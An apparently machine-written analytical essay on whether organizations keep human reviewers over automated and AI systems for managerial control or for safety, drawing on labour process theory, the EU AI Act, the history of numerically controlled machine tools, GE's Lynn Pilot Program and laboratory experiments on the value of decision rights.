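# Do organizations keep humans in the loop for managerial control or for safety?

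## Two reasons to keep a human in the loop, and how to tell them apart

Many organizations that automate a task still require a person to approve what the automated system does, or allow a person to stop it. Engineers and lawyers call this arrangement a human in the loop. For example, a caseworker signs off on a benefit decision that software has proposed, or a programmer approves a command before an AI agent runs it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps without a human instruction at each step.

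Organizations usually justify keeping a human in the loop on safety grounds, since machines make mistakes and a person may catch some of them. Historians and sociologists of work explain similar arrangements in factories and offices differently. They argue that managers like to keep control over work and will sometimes give up efficiency to do so. If firms supervise autonomous AI closely because it errs, supervision should decrease as the systems improve, but if managers supervise it because approving work gives them authority, supervision may continue after it stops being useful. In that case it may also work badly, because nobody chose the reviewers or gave them time for the purpose of catching errors.

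### What the terms mean

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop narrowly, as an individual involved in one algorithmic decision, and then explain why they distrust this definition. Whether a system has a human in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. An elevator has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to a requested floor, since operators no longer do this, but it does have one if the task includes choosing the floor.

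Practitioners also distinguish positions around the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person in the loop, who approves each decision; a person on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions; and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and people start rubber-stamping when volume is high. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall performance scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. If "human in the loop" is used broadly to mean anyone able to stop the system, it includes the monitor too.

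Managerial control means managers' power to direct work, see it being done and decide what counts as done. Human review is oversight for control when an organization keeps it because it preserves someone's authority over the work, and oversight for safety when the organization keeps it because it expects the review to prevent harm. The way to judge oversight for safety is to see whether it prevents harm. European law treats oversight as a safety measure. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, says that oversight of high-risk systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, with measures in proportion to those risks.

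The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU institutions' own use of personal data, sets a similar standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines oversight as effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Following work by Sterz and colleagues, it says the overseer needs a means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Polish employment offices show what happens without the freedom to override. Between 2014 and 2019 they ran an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but they also had heavy workloads and little training, and in some offices a local manager discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Those managers, who held the real authority, protected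 their own position by weakening the advisers' oversight.

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer catches. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers this rate. The AI Act names automation bias and asks providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Crootof and colleagues had complained that the 2021 draft gave no guidance on how to do this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats the Act's explicit mention of the bias as a legal puzzle in its own right.

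Automation bias is harder to measure than to allege. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the rating. That alone is little evidence of automation bias, because officers should follow a good rating. One would need to know how often they followed it when it was wrong.

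### Labour process theory

Labour process theory studies how managers use control to turn hired time into completed work. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, trace the theory to Marx's distinction between labour power, a person's capacity to work for an agreed period, and labour, the actual effort. An employer buys labour power, but the wage contract does not settle how much of it becomes the labour that production needs, so someone has to make sure the work gets done.

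Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which revived the subject, argued that managers dealt with this by separating conception from execution. They moved planning and design into the office and left workers with narrow, repetitive tasks that required less skill and paid less. Braverman's main example was scientific management, Frederick W. Taylor's practice of timing each motion and prescribing the best one.

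Critics replied that Braverman had portrayed workers as too passive. Andrew Friedman described two strategies that managers choose between. Direct control relies on close supervision and leaves workers minimal discretion; Friedman wrote that it "treats workers as though they were machines". Responsible autonomy gives workers some leeway in the hope that they will use it for the firm. Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain*, divided control into directing work, evaluating it and disciplining workers, and described three forms. Simple control is the personal authority of a boss or foreman. Technical control is built into the machinery and the flow of work, as on an assembly line, where the belt sets the pace. Bureaucratic control works through written rules, job classifications and career ladders.

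These categories apply reasonably well to software. A person who approves every action of an AI agent exercises something like direct control. Giving the agent a budget and auditing its work later resembles responsible autonomy. A permission system that blocks certain commands, no matter who issues them, is technical control.

Qin and Cheon read Friedman and Edwards as arguing that managers seek control mainly because profit requires it, rather than from a desire to dominate. This makes it harder to accuse firms of putting control before efficiency. A control-reducing technology is a tool or practice that raises output or accuracy but reduces the authority of the managers who must approve it. A firm that rejects one may be making a sound business decision if the technology would leave it unable to tell whether its staff were working. The stronger claim is that managers keep control even when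 the firm would do better without it, and testing that claim requires looking at what the managers themselves would lose.

### Who inside the firm resists

In a February 2026 working paper, Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School consider what happens when a new system would diminish the person who holds the decision right over it, meaning the recognized authority to make that choice. They use the term "self-disruptive technologies" for systems that improve the organization's performance but reduce the authority, discretion or legitimacy of the role that must approve the purchase. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma* summarizes the three threats they identify. Role compression turns a job of deciding into a job of monitoring. Control shift moves discretion elsewhere, to a central analytics team or to the algorithm. Span erosion shrinks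 the manager's influence over people, budgets or processes, even when the title stays the same. A procurement manager might therefore delay an AI tool that demonstrably cuts costs, because it centralizes decisions that gave the manager influence.

Narayandas and Zhang advise sellers and executives to bundle the technology with measures that let a manager accept it without losing face, including guardrails that preserve the manager's authority through override rights. A firm that followed this advice would put a human in the loop to win the manager's consent, regardless of how well the manager catches errors. However, the supervisor and the procurement manager are only illustrations, and they don't show how often such threats decide a purchase.

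The people who would gain from the technology are in the firm too. Gans, in *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*, models a firm with two divisions, A and B, and a central manager who decides whether to adopt something that uses only B's resources. Adoption brings B a gain, G, and A a loss, K. Without internal conflict the firm adopts when G is at least K. Gans then adds grievance. A division manager who does not get the preferred outcome "shades", which can mean lower quality, padded costs, working to rule or incessant complaint. Shading costs the firm a fraction θ of whatever that manager missed. Adopting therefore costs the firm an extra θ_A × K, from A, while refusing costs it θ_B × G, from B. Putting these together, the central manager adopts when

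(1 + θ_B) × G ≥ (1 + θ_A) × K.

If the divisions are equally able to shade, the brackets cancel and the firm makes the same decision as it would without politics, although it still loses something to the dispute. In an invented example where G is 10 and K is 8, adoption is worth 2. If A can shade at 0.5 and B only at 0.1, the firm compares 11 with 12 and refuses. If G is instead 8 and K is 10, and A can shade at 0.1 and B at 0.5, the firm compares 12 with 11 and adopts a technology that loses it 2. Gans suggests that this second kind of mistake may help explain Blockbuster's early video-on-demand service, which the company launched before enough households had broadband, but admits that only a detailed history could confirm it.

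The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Gans gives the decision to a central manager who is in effect the firm's owner, and assumes that division managers care about their divisions' profits but get no private benefit of control, meaning a personal gain from holding a decision, apart from any gain to the firm. Gans notes that if adoption needed A's cooperation, A would in effect have a veto. Narayandas and Zhang describe a firm in which A signs the purchase order. So we should expect resistance where the person who stands to lose from adoption has the right to decide on it. Where the centre decides, the forecast depends on who can make more trouble, and Gans allows that people may fight harder over a loss than over a missed gain.

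### A small model of one approval step

The following illustration, with invented numbers, puts the private benefit and the safety benefit into one formula. Human review costs c per decision. Errors occur at rate e, each uncaught error costs L, and the reviewer catches a share d of them. Review then saves d × e × L on an average decision, and it pays the firm if

d × e × L > c.

The manager who decides whether to keep the review receives a share s of the firm's profit, and a private benefit b each time a decision passes through the review. That manager keeps it if

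s × (d × e × L − c) + b > 0.

Suppose 1% of decisions contain an error that costs the firm $100, and a human review costs $2 and catches half of these errors. Each review saves an average of 50 cents, so the firm loses $1.50 per decision. A manager with a 5% share of profit bears 7.5 cents of that loss, and has reason to keep the review if the private benefit is worth more than 7.5 cents. Over 10,000 decisions, the firm would lose $15,000, of which the manager would bear $750. A manager who valued being asked at 10 cents per decision would gain $1,000 in private benefit and come out $250 ahead.

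If an error instead costs $1,000, review prevents $5 of expected loss for $2, and the firm should want it. The same manager keeps review in both cases, so we can learn almost nothing about motive from seeing a human review high-stakes decisions. We can learn more when an error costs less than the break-even point, here $400, or when an alternative becomes available. If an automated check costs ten cents and catches 60% of the $1,000 errors, it saves a net $5.90 per decision, compared with $3 for the human, and the firm should switch. The manager's share of the improvement is 14.5 cents, and a manager whose private benefit from human review exceeds that will find reasons to keep the human.

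Managers' private interests can produce too little oversight as easily as too much, because the private benefit of review can also be negative. Checking is dull and makes enemies. When an error costs $1,000, the manager's share of the net gain from review is 15 cents, so a manager who would give up more than that to avoid the nuisance will let review lapse, even though the firm loses money.

Slow adoption may also have nothing to do with b. *The Checking Problem* (2026) considers the possibility that the cost of checking limits what regulated firms deploy more than the frequency of errors does. If checking an output takes far less work than producing it, as when software extracts fields from a document, a tool saves money even if someone reviews everything. A firm may withhold AI from judgement-heavy work simply because checking the output would take nearly as much work as making the decision.

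### What each motive predicts

An organization that keeps humans in the loop for safety will probably concentrate review where errors are harmful or hard to reverse, measure how often reviewers catch errors, and remove the human once a better check exists. If the motive is control, senior people will probably approve the steps where others can see them do it, while dangerous but obscure steps may go unreviewed. Human review will also probably continue after a better check becomes available.

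The detection rate can be measured. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting known faults among the items for review and counting how many the reviewer catches, and comparing how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine errs. In the illustration above, where the machine errs in 1% of decisions, a reviewer who catches half the errors should make about 50 justified corrections in every 10,000 decisions, so one who makes none is not reviewing, even if the documented process includes a review.

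Poor results from human review do not prove that an organization wanted control. It can want safety and still give reviewers too little time, or fail to prevent automation bias. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice, and these can arise from neglect as well as design. The organization's response on learning that its reviewers catch little is better evidence of its motive. If it wants safety, it has a reason to change or replace the review, but if it wants control, it has no such reason because the reviewers' sign-off still serves that purpose.

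### Other reasons to keep a person there

A firm may want a person in the loop to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues point out that where liability falls on the human involved at the moment of decision, designers benefit from having one there, even if that person has no effective way to change the outcome. Madeleine Elish named this person the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Whether a firm wants someone to blame or wants control, it can accept a low detection rate, so planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them cannot distinguish the two motives. The reviewer's position in the hierarchy might, because a firm can most easily shift blame to the nearest operator, who is often junior, whereas approval meant to maintain authority tends to be given by people higher up.

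The law can also require human involvement or give firms a reason to add it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation imposes extra duties on firms that make "solely automated" decisions with significant effects. A firm can avoid these duties by involving a human, though lawyers dispute how much involvement is enough. In the United States, software usually doesn't need approval as a medical device if it supports a clinician's decision and the clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. The Duke University team behind Sepsis Watch, a sepsis alert system, worked with regulators to make sure it wouldn't need that approval.

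The AI Act's timetable offers a partial test of whether firms keep human reviewers because the law requires it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing from late July, reports that amendments now in force have moved the duties for many high-risk systems, including human oversight, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which carries the EU Council's announcement, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI inside products. Until those dates, Article 14 cannot compel a firm to keep a reviewer for these systems, although some firms will prepare early and the data protection rules apply throughout.

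An AI system's unreliability can also be a reason to keep a human in the loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Either safety concerns or a desire for managerial control could explain that figure. The paper also cites READY, an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Two firms with identical motives and almost equally accurate systems could therefore differ by nearly ten points in how much of the work their people check, and an outsider might mistake that gap for a difference in management culture.

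Organizations may also keep humans in the loop so that reviewers keep putting effort into their judgement. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) draws on economic theory in which an employer chooses not to delegate to an AI system, even when it is more accurate than the staff, because people who expect the machine to decide stop investing in their judgement. The firm keeps the human in the loop for its own benefit, but not to make the present decision safer or to preserve anyone's authority.

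### Two analogies for AI

The view that managers act to keep control could support opposite forecasts about how readily they will adopt AI. If AI resembles telework, managers lose sight of the work. When an agent runs for hours and returns a finished product, its manager can inspect the result but can't watch it being made, much like the manager of a remote employee. Managers who responded to remote work with return-to-office mandates should then hold AI back. If AI instead resembles machinery that records every step and follows instructions, managers gain control and should adopt it quickly, as David Noble argued they did with numerically controlled machine tools.

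Recent work gives the machinery analogy some support. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI shifts control by writing down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and by letting whoever holds the AI process far more information. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study, found that managers valued workplace AI for oversight and coordination, while workers received instructions whose logic they could not fully see. Mikamoto (2026), in *Real Subsumption and AI*, extends Braverman with examples from Japanese manufacturing, arguing that AI takes workers' knowledge as data without the resistance that managers with stopwatches used to meet.

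But Mikamoto concludes that capital then no longer needs managers as go-betweens, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms with less autonomy for local managers. Goldfarb's comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, attributes this to headquarters being able to reach local knowledge without leaving the decision to local people. The workshops behind *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) dealt mostly with how software clones of managers might extend managers' authority, yet several managers worried that real ones would become optional. The machinery analogy may therefore hold for headquarters, while the branch manager faces something closer to telework or worse. If so, the same desire for control would lead headquarters to buy a system sooner and branch managers to delay using it.

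## Numerically controlled machine tools

Much of the support for the belief that managers welcome machinery when it strengthens their control comes from one industry. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) is a history of how American firms automated machine tools, the lathes, milling machines and drills that cut metal parts to shape. Engineers developed two ways of doing this after the Second World War, and Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force preferred one partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor.

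On a conventional machine tool, a skilled machinist reads the drawing of a part, decides the order of the cuts, and sets the cutting speed and the feed, the rate at which the tool advances through the metal. To automate small batches, engineers needed a machine that could switch from one part to another when someone changed a stored program. The two methods of automation differed in where that program came from.

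### Recording a machinist or writing instructions

In record-playback, a machinist created the program by making the first part by hand, or by guiding a stylus along a template if the part had a curved surface. Sensors turned the movement along each axis into electrical signals, which a recorder stored on magnetic tape. When an operator played the tape back, the signals drove motors that repeated the movements and cut another part. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated such a system in 1947. It reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the template-copying machines then on sale.

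In 1952 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine, built with Air Force money. To make a part with this kind of machine, a programmer in an office studied the drawing, worked out every operation needed, and wrote down in numbers where the tool should go, how fast, and in what order. Curves required a lot of calculation, usually by computer. The office then punched the instructions into a paper tape, and a control unit beside the machine converted the holes into pulses that moved the motors. Because the programmer wrote the instructions before anyone cut metal, someone had to run a trial part, look for mistakes in the program, and send the tape back for correction.

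Noble compared record-playback to the player pianos that reproduced a pianist's recorded performance. He compared numerical control to the Jacquard loom of 1804, for which a designer worked out the pattern on graph paper and punched it into cards. A recording captured what a machinist did without thinking, such as making small adjustments for a worn tool. Record-playback also left the machinist in charge of feeds, speeds and the number of cuts, and therefore of how long the job took. Every new part or design change would again need a machinist. Numerical control moved all of these choices to the programmer, and a manager could know in advance how many minutes the job should take. Labour process theorists would see this as the separation of planning from doing that Braverman described.

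But both methods threatened skilled jobs. GE's engineers promoted record-playback as a way to multiply the work of a few outstanding machinists and hire cheaper operators for everything else. The machinists who remained would have kept the job of programming.

### Why buyers chose numerical control

The GE project began just after the company lost the 1946 strike to a union whose organizers were nearly all machinists, toolmakers or machine operators. Lemuel Boulware, the vice president who reshaped labour relations after the strike, reportedly told managers that employees must never again believe they were in control.

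Noble's most direct evidence of a control motive comes from GE staff who remembered how customers and managers reacted. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, said that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", whereas numerical control gave it to managers, and asked why managers shouldn't have it. John Dutcher, a consulting engineer, recalled that Bethlehem Steel had complained about operators who decided for themselves how many steel rolls to finish in a day. GE designed an automatic grinding machine that let managers set the number instead. Dutcher said record-playback could not have done this.

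These are recollections, some given about thirty years later, from the people who were selling the equipment. The same people remembered other reasons for the system's failure. It had some two hundred electronic tubes, which alarmed factory managers. It copied any error in the template, and its motors added error during both recording and playback. Holmes ran out of money before he could show a finished version. GE also marketed the system to machine tool builders, not to the factories that would use it, and Holmes's superior thought factories would have wanted it if they had known about it. GE sold one complete system, which it then converted to a form of numerical control.

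The Air Force mattered more than any of these customers because it was paying. Thomas Edwards, who first monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, argued in 1951 that recording movements would be much cheaper than computing them, but his superiors had already invested heavily in MIT's digital work. By the end of 1955 the Air Force had switched $100 million worth of machine orders from template copying to numerical control, and had bought more than a hundred numerically controlled machines for aircraft firms to try at public expense. Noble could not fully document the Air Force's reasons because someone had destroyed vital Air Force records before he began.

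The subsidy weakens the view that managers were eager for control. The MIT work of 1952 to 1955 did not lead any aerospace company to risk its own money on numerical control. Managers may well have liked the prospect of taking decisions off the shop floor, but not enough to pay for an expensive, unproven machine. They embraced it once the government paid.

An episode at Ford comes closer to isolating the control motive. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's tool and die shop at Dearborn, Michigan, devised a simple way for machinists to write numerical control programs for straight cuts. He spent a few hours teaching it to two machinists who had never programmed, then had them prepare tapes for three typical parts. Ford's programming office prepared tapes for the same parts with its computer language. Kuhn's method took a quarter of the time and cost 20% as much. The shop then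 used it for all its straight-cut work for a year and a half. As contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers complained that numerical control was removing jobs from its members and insisted that workers keep doing the programming. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to go back to the programming office's method.

The method's cost had not changed, so the timing suggests that Ford gave it up over who would control the work. However, the main source is Kuhn himself, and the trial covered only three parts. Ford could also have been protecting its profits. Once the union had won programming for its members, it could have bargained over pay and staffing for that work in every later contract, and avoiding this might have been worth more to Ford than cheap tapes.

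In an interview with the Multinational Monitor (1984), Noble cited a study of metalworking in which direct labour made up about 10% of production costs but attracted 80% of the engineering effort. This is at most suggestive evidence that more than cost was at stake. A machinist's decisions affect how much scrap a shop produces and how long costly equipment stands idle, so engineers could have had good economic reasons to concentrate on direct labour despite its small share of costs.

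### Why skilled operators stayed at the machines

Managers expected the new machines to need less skill. In a 1969 study cited by Noble, Earl Lundgren found that managers in all seven Midwestern shops he studied intended to move as much planning as possible into the office. Some firms put numerical control operators in a lower pay grade. Many used "tape time", the number of minutes the program should take, to set the pace of work.

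The operator remained in the loop and could use override controls to slow the machine, change its feed or stop it. A production manager at TRW, a manufacturer in Cleveland, looked forward to locking these controls, which would leave the operator "helpless".

The machines were not reliable enough for that. Tools wore down, rough castings varied in shape, and metal that had seemed rigid sprang back when released from its clamps. Programmers also made mistakes. In 1967 John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at Westinghouse, described a tape with 80 positions that skipped from the 39th to the 41st. A new tape would have taken two hours, so Glavin put in the missing step by hand. On another occasion the programmer had told the table to move while a two-inch drill was still seven inches inside a hole. The drill flew fifty feet down the shop and knocked off a helper's hat. Glavin was not officially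 required to know how to read tapes, but after this he decided to learn.

TRW, Boeing and the lathe maker Warner and Swasey had planned to save money on skilled labor, but they later raised the grade or pay of their numerical control operators because an inattentive operator could ruin an expensive part or the machine itself. Managers reluctantly kept these operators because the automation made errors. This is close to oversight for safety, although much of the harm the operators prevented was ruined parts.

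Operators could use the override to slow a cut and save a part, but also to make the job last longer. Managers distrusted it because, from the office, both looked like a job that had overrun its tape time. A manufacturing engineer at GE's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, drew up a plan to lock the overrides, but GE did not carry it out. Lynn's operators sometimes reacted to being treated as button-pushers by only pushing the buttons and letting the machine turn out scrap. They could see the errors but had stopped caring to correct them, so a reviewer's detection rate can evidently fall for reasons other than automation bias.

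### The Pilot Program at Lynn

By 1968 Lynn had 52 numerically controlled machines, which had cost more than $5 million, and it planned to double the number. The lathes in Building 74 were a bottleneck, with high scrap and staff turnover. A team of local managers concluded that the way management had designed the operators' jobs was to blame, and proposed an experiment in which operators would make more of the decisions.

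The Pilot Program started that autumn with seven lathes and 21 volunteers, spread over three shifts. The volunteers had no foreman and chose their own lunch breaks. They helped correct tapes, diagnose faults, repair fixtures and inspect parts. GE declined to define their responsibilities more exactly, saying that the purpose of the experiment was to find out what operators could do. It paid them a 10% bonus and paid for an 18-minute overlap between shifts so that one crew could brief the next. From June 1970 the volunteers also scheduled the work and handled the paperwork. In 1971 GE extended the program to the area's sixty or so operators and raised the original group's bonus to 16%.

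The union agreed because GE was abolishing piecework in the same building and the union hoped to turn the bonus into a permanent higher rate. Experienced workers on piecework had earned more than anyone else in the plant.

Accounts of the results conflict. Noble reports that output and machine use rose and losses fell once the operators took over scheduling. The union cited a net saving of $190,000, based on 1970 figures from Austin De Groat, the program's manager. Yet De Groat, who supported the program, told a superior in February 1971 that operators were happier but not "significantly more productive". R. D. Grimes, a General Motors executive who visited in June 1972, reported that scrap had fallen and the bottleneck had gone, but said GE could not prove any saving because it had no reliable starting figures and its products had changed. A month later GE told the union that it saw no improvement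 in machine use or quality and no significant fall in labour cost. In 1974 one manager put the program's cost at $800,000 a year. That is more than $13,000 for each of about sixty people, far more than a bonus of 10 or 16% could explain, and Noble gives no breakdown.

GE's negative verdict is hard to trust because its main measure, machine use, was the share of working time that a machine spent running under its tape. An operator who interrupted the tape to save a part would lower that score, even though the experiment was supposed to encourage exactly this kind of judgement. The favourable reports are also hard to interpret. The operators were volunteers on extra pay, and some of the best had come from the area that did the earlier rough cutting, which then sent poorer parts to Building 74. Nobody could have separated the effect of greater autonomy from the effects of pay and selection.

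The reasons for ending the program are better documented. In May 1971 Don Sorenson, an employee relations manager at GE's headquarters, asked what it would mean in the long run to delegate management responsibilities to hourly employees, "especially in a unionized plant", and whether the company was paying too much. The union wanted the scheme extended to the rest of the building, including conventional machines, and unions at other GE plants were taking an interest. In 1972 the managers at Lynn told the union that the program threatened the company's pay structure. Two years later they agreed to continue it for a trial period, but only with foremen back on every shift. Morale and the measurements deteriorated, and in February 1975 GE gave notice that it was ending the program, saying it could not manage such an operation. It phased out the bonuses by 1979.

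Noble concluded that GE knowingly gave up profitable production to keep its power, and he reports that Building 74 became a bottleneck again. His evidence is stronger on power than on profit. Managers at headquarters clearly worried about authority, but they also worried about pay, and no one can say what the company gave up without a sound measure of output. There is also no second full account to check his against. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a study in 1975 but dropped it because GE would not take part.

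Managers disagreed about the experiment. Local managers, who were responsible for the scrap and the delays, designed it and argued for it to their superiors. Foremen were hostile to it because it made them unnecessary, and headquarters, which had less to gain from one building's output, feared the precedent. In this case, managers' willingness to give up control seems to have depended on whether they would get credit for the result.

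### Rival explanations and later surveys

Noble's book had a sharply divided reception, according to *David Noble*, a memorial article from the Society for the History of Technology. One technical objection is that record-playback could reproduce only what a machinist could do by hand or with a template, and military aircraft required more than that. According to an article published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 1958), supersonic flight demanded parts with maximum strength and minimum weight. Aircraft makers therefore wanted to mill whole sections from solid plate instead of riveting pieces together. The Air Force was soon thinking of machines that moved along five axes at once, which no machinist could steer by hand.

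This gave the Air Force a good reason to choose numerical control, whether or not it also wanted control over labour. It explains less about the rest of industry. David Gossard, an engineer at MIT, estimated that 80% of the uses of numerical control outside aerospace needed only curves in a flat plane with a separately programmed depth, or something simpler. Noble argues that record-playback could have served these shops alongside numerical control. But the small firms that tried to sell it lacked money, and government contracts drew the large control manufacturers elsewhere. Record-playback might therefore have failed even if no manager had cared who wrote the programs.

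From 1961, factories bought industrial robots that a worker programmed by guiding the arm through a weld or a coat of paint, the same method as record-playback. Programming them in an office was a poor alternative because their movements were very hard to describe mathematically. Managers who objected in principle to shop-floor programming evidently accepted it when nothing else worked as well.

Other critics doubt that Noble's factories were typical. In an exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows both questioned whether numerical control generally makes workers less skilled. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die computing firm, wrote that aerospace accounted for under 10% of installations. He agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but said that small job shops used the technology to broaden machinists' work. Fallows, who had reviewed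 Noble's book, admired its history of the invention but found its general claims about automation overstated.

Maryellen Kelley's research supports these objections more firmly. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, she drew on a study of US plants of various sizes and found that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control of the machines, so neither strict management control nor worker-centred control described the plants well. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), she then examined what distinguished the workplaces that let blue-collar workers program. If the same technology could be used with or without blue-collar programming, numerical control did not by itself determine who held authority. However, the plants she studied used later machines with microprocessors, so her findings cannot show what managers wanted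 in 1950.

Numerical control also raised productivity in the long run. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares industries by their exposure to computerized numerical control between 1970 and 2010. The more exposed industries raised output per worker and cut production jobs, although union members avoided the job losses. A manager in 1980 could therefore have justified buying these machines without wanting more power over workers. Nobody can make the same comparison for record-playback, because no firm ever used it on a large scale.

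Noble's evidence shows that many managers expected numerical control to move decisions into the office and saw this as an advantage. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they rejected a better machine to achieve this, and Kelley's findings show that the factories Noble studied do not represent the general pattern.

If managers treated AI as they did numerical control, they would quickly adopt systems that follow instructions written by managers or specialists and reduce dependence on the discretion of staff, at least when the price is right. They would keep people beside these systems for as long as the systems made damaging errors, but would be tempted to limit those people's power to intervene, since an employee who can stop a machine can also slow it down. Arrangements that give employees more discretion, such as letting them decide how to use AI agents and what counts as finished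 work, would be the most likely to meet resistance. At Lynn, local managers with a production problem were willing to give employees more discretion, but headquarters stopped the practice from spreading.

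## Keeping the decision at the cost of a better one: experiments and company prediction markets

General Electric had several possible reasons for ending the Pilot Program at Lynn, and nobody can now work out how much its managers cared about keeping their authority. Economists can isolate that motive better in a laboratory, by designing a choice in which people earn more money if they give up a decision. Because nobody in the experiment is harmed either way, safety can't explain why someone would keep the decision.

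### Paying to keep a decision

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, paired students in Zurich as a principal and an agent. Each pair saw 36 cards on a screen, including one face-up card that paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite and paid the principal 40 points, another was the agent's favourite and paid the agent 40, and the rest paid nothing. The principal started with the right to pick the card but could give that right to the agent. Both players then chose how hard to search, from 0 to 100. This number was their percentage chance of learning every card's value, and higher numbers cost more points. The player without the right to pick could only recommend a card.

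Giving up the right made sense when the agent's favourite card also paid the principal well. In the version with the most to gain, it paid the principal 35 points. Standard theory predicts that a principal who keeps control will search at 45 and the agent at 35. The principal then has a 45% chance of finding the 40-point card, otherwise follows the agent's recommendation if there is one, and otherwise takes the 10 points. After the cost of searching, the principal expects

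0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 0.35 × 35 + 0.55 × 0.65 × 10 − 5.06 ≈ 23.3 points.

If the principal delegates, the agent should search harder, at 55, and the principal can ease off to 25. The principal then expects

0.55 × 35 + 0.45 × 0.25 × 40 + 0.45 × 0.75 × 10 − 1.56 ≈ 25.6 points.

A principal who wanted only money would therefore always delegate. But principals delegated 42.7% of the time, and those who did earned 44.5% more than those who kept control. In a version with a smaller predicted gain (24.0 points against 23.3), they delegated 35.5% of the time.

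The experimenters asked principals how hard they expected agents to work. By those estimates, delegating would have paid better in 92% of the cases where principals kept control in the first version, so expecting agents to be lazy explains few of those decisions. Inexperience was not the main reason either. In a longer session of 50 rounds, with a stronger incentive to delegate, principals delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half. The stakes were modest, as the main sessions lasted an hour and paid about $35 on average.

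The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. Some delegated, found their own favourite card, and then saw the agent pick a different one. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had found nothing, although both received the same payoff from the agent's card. Fehr and colleagues suggest regret explains this, since these principals knew they would have earned more by keeping the right to decide. A manager who let an AI agent decide, and then saw it make a mistake the manager would have avoided, could feel the same regret.

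Players who held the right to pick also searched harder than was profitable, while between 30% and 50% of those without it did not search at all, even though a little searching cost almost nothing. A human in the loop whose advice someone else can ignore may likewise stop looking, as some operators at Lynn did.

Keeping control and delegating are also different gambles, and a person might prefer one because of its risks. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated such preferences from the value of the decision right. They first asked each principal for the lowest agent effort at which the principal would delegate. At that effort, the principal finds keeping the decision and delegating it equally attractive, and each option amounts to a lottery with known prizes and chances. The experimenters later showed the same person the two lotteries with no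 decision right attached and asked what sure payment each was worth. Suppose someone valued the keeping-control lottery at 100 points and the delegation lottery at 115. Since that person had treated the two as equal when the first came with the right to decide, the right must have been worth 15 points. The large majority of subjects placed a positive value on it.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a simpler task with no conflict of interest. Participants estimated their own and a partner's chances of answering a quiz question correctly, then bet on one of the two. To maximize their expected winnings, they should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, but they did so in 64.9%. As a result, the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings.

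In the 2012 draft of *The Control Premium*, 108 participants bet for a $20 prize. The draft estimates that they would pay an average of between 62 cents and $1.19 a bet for control. The gap in their choices, 59.9% against 56.3%, was smaller than in the published version. The preference for control also varied. Of the 84 people whose choices the researchers could analyse individually, 45 never bet against their own estimates. Almost everyone backed the likelier answer when its chances were more than 20 percentage points better, so the wish for control mattered mainly when the chances were close.

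### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

None of those experiments involved a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and the researchers told them truthfully that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

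A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. The share who chose the model was 47% when they could not adjust the forecasts, 71% when they could move them by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2.

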